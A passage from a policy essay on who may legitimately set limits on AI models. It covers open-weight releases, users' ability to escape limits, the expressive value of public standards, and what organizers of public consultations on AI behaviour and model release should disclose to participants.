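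Suppose the US Congress banned the publication of models that can break into company networks. The ban would threaten American developers with penalties, and most of the people who run these developers can vote in American elections. A hospital in Kenya that had hoped to use such a model to check its own systems would have no vote. On Miller's view, the ban would deny the hospital an option without coercing it, but Goodin would still count the hospital as affected.

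If Congress allowed publication instead, foreigners would still have no vote, including those later harmed by attackers using the model. They also have no vote when a company releases weights on its own initiative. The scope objection therefore applies as much to permitting or publishing a model as to restricting one, and publication is harder to reverse.

When OpenAI announced its grants for democratic experiments, it wrote that no individual, company or even country should dictate how AI behaves. It also suggested that people in a particular area might be best placed to answer some local questions. Both ideas are sensible, but a downloadable model puts them in tension, because a rule that people in one place choose for themselves may affect people elsewhere.

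Some bounds have a stronger claim on people outside the group that chose them because they repeat what nearly everyone has already accepted. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons and forbids helping others to make them. A panel in one country that votes against AI help with nerve agents therefore applies a standard that most foreign governments have accepted. A panel that sets rules for erotica or political tone has a weaker claim on outsiders because it can't rely on any comparable agreement.

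### The freedom to leave

Being able to escape a bound may also make the bound more legitimate. A rule interferes less with people who can easily avoid it, and the less it interferes with someone, the easier it is to justify to them. For example, an adult who objects to OpenAI's limits on erotica can use an open-weight model, so OpenAI can set a cautious rule for a mass-market product without deciding what every adult may read.

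The argument holds only if people can really leave. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that poor people consent to their government by staying in the country. He compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Someone with a good laptop and some patience can leave ChatGPT for a small open model, but someone who needs the abilities of Kimi K3 can't really leave for it without the hardware to run it or access to a host.

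Exit can also make a bound worse over time. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to a failing organization: leaving it, which he called exit, and complaining to try to change it, which he called voice. He had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed inefficient even though trucks competed with them. The customers who cared most had switched to trucks, so the railways lost their most demanding critics, and the state covered the railways' losses.

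Something similar could happen with AI. Security researchers know better than most people which refusals are mistaken. If they move to open models, the company may hear mainly from users who are never affected by the rule, and the public may think the rule has no drawbacks. This need not happen. Hirschman also thought that a credible threat to leave can make complaints more effective, and Hugging Face publicized its problem after switching. A consultation could counter the effect by recruiting former users as well as current ones.

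The most serious reply is that the people who can leave a rule aren't the ones harmed when they do. If John's neighbor avoids OpenAI's rule by using another model, John still has to live with the effects of the letter. A girl whose classmate makes a sexual deepfake of her gains nothing from the classmate's choice of models. Hirschman saw a version of this problem in schools. Parents who move their children to a private school still live in a community that depends on the public schools, so they still bear some of the consequences when those schools decline.

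Being able to escape a bound therefore makes it easier to justify when it mainly protects the user, or when reasonable people disagree about taste. This does much less to justify a bound that protects others, because the person who most needs protection is usually not the user. For those bounds, letting dissenters appeal or apply for an exemption may be a fairer way to treat them, since somebody can check who is asking and why.

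Being able to escape a limit also reduces the damage a bad one can do. R1 1776 let readers outside China avoid political censorship they had never accepted. People who will never remove a limit may still have reason to want others to be able to, especially if they don't trust the company or government that sets the limits. But an open release gives the same freedom to people who want to escape limits for bad reasons.

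### A public standard

Defenders of a bound that some people can escape can also argue that it expresses a public judgment. When people vote against AI-generated abuse images, they declare that making them is wrong, and this may matter even if some people go on making them in private.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, defended a practical version of this argument in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996). Law makes statements as well as imposing penalties, and the statements can change social norms. Even where the police hardly ever fine anyone, people may clean up after their dogs because a rule has made it embarrassing not to. Sunstein thought a law's supporters should have reason to believe it will improve people's norms or behavior, and should oppose it if its consequences are bad, even if its message is good.

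Matthew Adler went further, arguing in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000) that what a law expresses has no moral importance of its own. This criticism largely does not apply to Sunstein's version, which relies on the law's effects. But his version makes the value of a symbolic bound a factual question, and for AI there is little direct evidence either way.

A public standard seems most likely to have an effect through organizations that depend on their reputation. If a download site, an employer or a cloud company is unsure whether to accept a certain kind of model, a clear public decision gives it a reason to refuse and an answer to customers who object. Civitai cited two new laws when it removed models of real people, although pressure from payment companies was the more immediate cause. A standard can also help people assign blame. Meta's ban on military use, for example, made it clear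 that the researchers who built ChatBIT had acted without permission.

Social norms are harder to apply to private users. Norms work partly because other people can see who breaks them, and nobody sees what a person does with a model at home. A public standard may still affect someone who wants to think of themselves as decent, but it will do little to sway a person who already knows that others disapprove and is making an effort to hide.

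A symbolic bound also has drawbacks. It can reassure people about a danger that remains, much as Governor Newsom feared California's SB 1047 would. It can also mislead the people who voted for it and use up political attention that might have gone to a more effective measure.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks public involvement on eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. It places consultation on the fourth rung and calls it tokenism when nothing ensures that officials will act on what they hear. An AI company's consultation can mislead participants in this way if the company is free to ignore their answers, or if it intends to follow them but has already published a model on which it can't enforce them. Participants might leave believing they had decided what AI may do, when they had only advised on the settings of one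 product.

The consultation still has value despite this second problem, but a decision deserves respect partly because the participants understood what they were deciding. If the organizers conceal or forget to mention how far the decision reaches, they weaken its claim to respect, even if the rule is good.

### What organizers should tell participants

In 2023, OpenAI listed poorly informed participants and "participation washing" (using public involvement to make a decision look more democratic than it is) among the ways a process can fail. It awarded grants partly based on whether the resulting information could guide action. But none of its eight suggested questions was about whether a model's weights should be public.

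Before people answer a question about bounds, the organizers should tell them which systems the result will govern and who has promised to carry it out. The organizers should also describe the main ways around the bound, fairly estimate how much effort each takes, and say whether the company already publishes a comparable model or plans to. Participants should know who can overrule them and when they will hear what happened to their proposals. If a limit depends on filtering training data, they should also know that their answer can affect only future models.

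Such information could influence people's answers, but that is no reason to withhold it. Some may decide that a rule that can be evaded isn't worth having, while others may ask for a stricter one. A long list of loopholes could unfairly discourage people unless they are also told that most users stay within the default. A neutral briefing would cover both, and the organizers could test different versions to see how much the wording changes the answers.

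The question should match what someone can do with the answer. The three questions below all concern tailored political messages, but each calls for a different decision.

| Question | Who could act on the answer | What participants most need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Should anyone be allowed to use AI to write political messages that exploit a particular person's weaknesses? | A legislature | How officials could detect a breach, and what the law already forbids |
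| Should ChatGPT refuse to write such messages? | OpenAI | Which other models would still write them, and how many users are likely to switch |
| Should a company publish a model that can write them, knowing that users can remove its refusals? | The developer before release, or a legislature | What similar models are already public, who benefits from the release, and that nobody can reverse it |

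A person could consistently answer no to the first question, yes to the second and yes to the third. They might want a law against the practice and want the most popular product to refuse to help with it, but think that withholding a whole model over one misuse would sacrifice too much. The same person might answer no to the third question when the misuse is help with nerve agents. A survey that covers only what AI may do can't distinguish these views.

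The question about release has to come first. Once a company has published a model's weights, the answer to the second question applies only to the service the company still hosts, and answering no to the third comes too late to affect that model. In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was in the early stages of seeking public input on its deployment policies as well as on system behavior. The decision to publish gpt-oss would have been a natural subject for public input, but the 2025 survey covered only behavior.

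### Deciding on release

A public decision against releasing a model may conflict with the common claim that open weights democratize AI, depending on what "democratize" means. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or influence how society governs it.

These four aims can conflict. Publishing weights lets more people use and develop AI, and may spread the profits to companies that build on the model. But if a developer decides alone to publish them, the public has no say in an irreversible choice that affects everyone. Seger and colleagues conclude that wider access alone shouldn't count as democratization, and that democratic governance should have the main role in settling conflicts among the aims. A public could therefore restrict a model democratically, even though fewer people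 could then use it.

One could reply, drawing on the July 2026 industry letter's point about independence, that people who have access only through a few hosts may have influence only as long as those hosts keep listening. This is a good reason for the public to weigh the loss of independence whenever it considers a restriction, but the risk doesn't entitle a developer to make the decision for everyone.

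In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), Johannes Himmelreich argues that more participation would duplicate existing institutions, take a lot of time and money, and could create new injustices. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already govern AI more democratic. His argument is persuasive for decisions about release, since a regulator, unlike a survey, can compel a developer to wait. It is less persuasive for questions such as how a chatbot should discuss religion, which many people would not want the government to settle.

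*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much decision-making power an organization has transferred to a democratic process, from none, through advice, to binding authority. An organizer could use it to tell participants precisely how much power they have. Open-weight models would also require a measure of how many of the systems in use a decision can affect, because even a binding vote could leave every downloaded copy unchanged.
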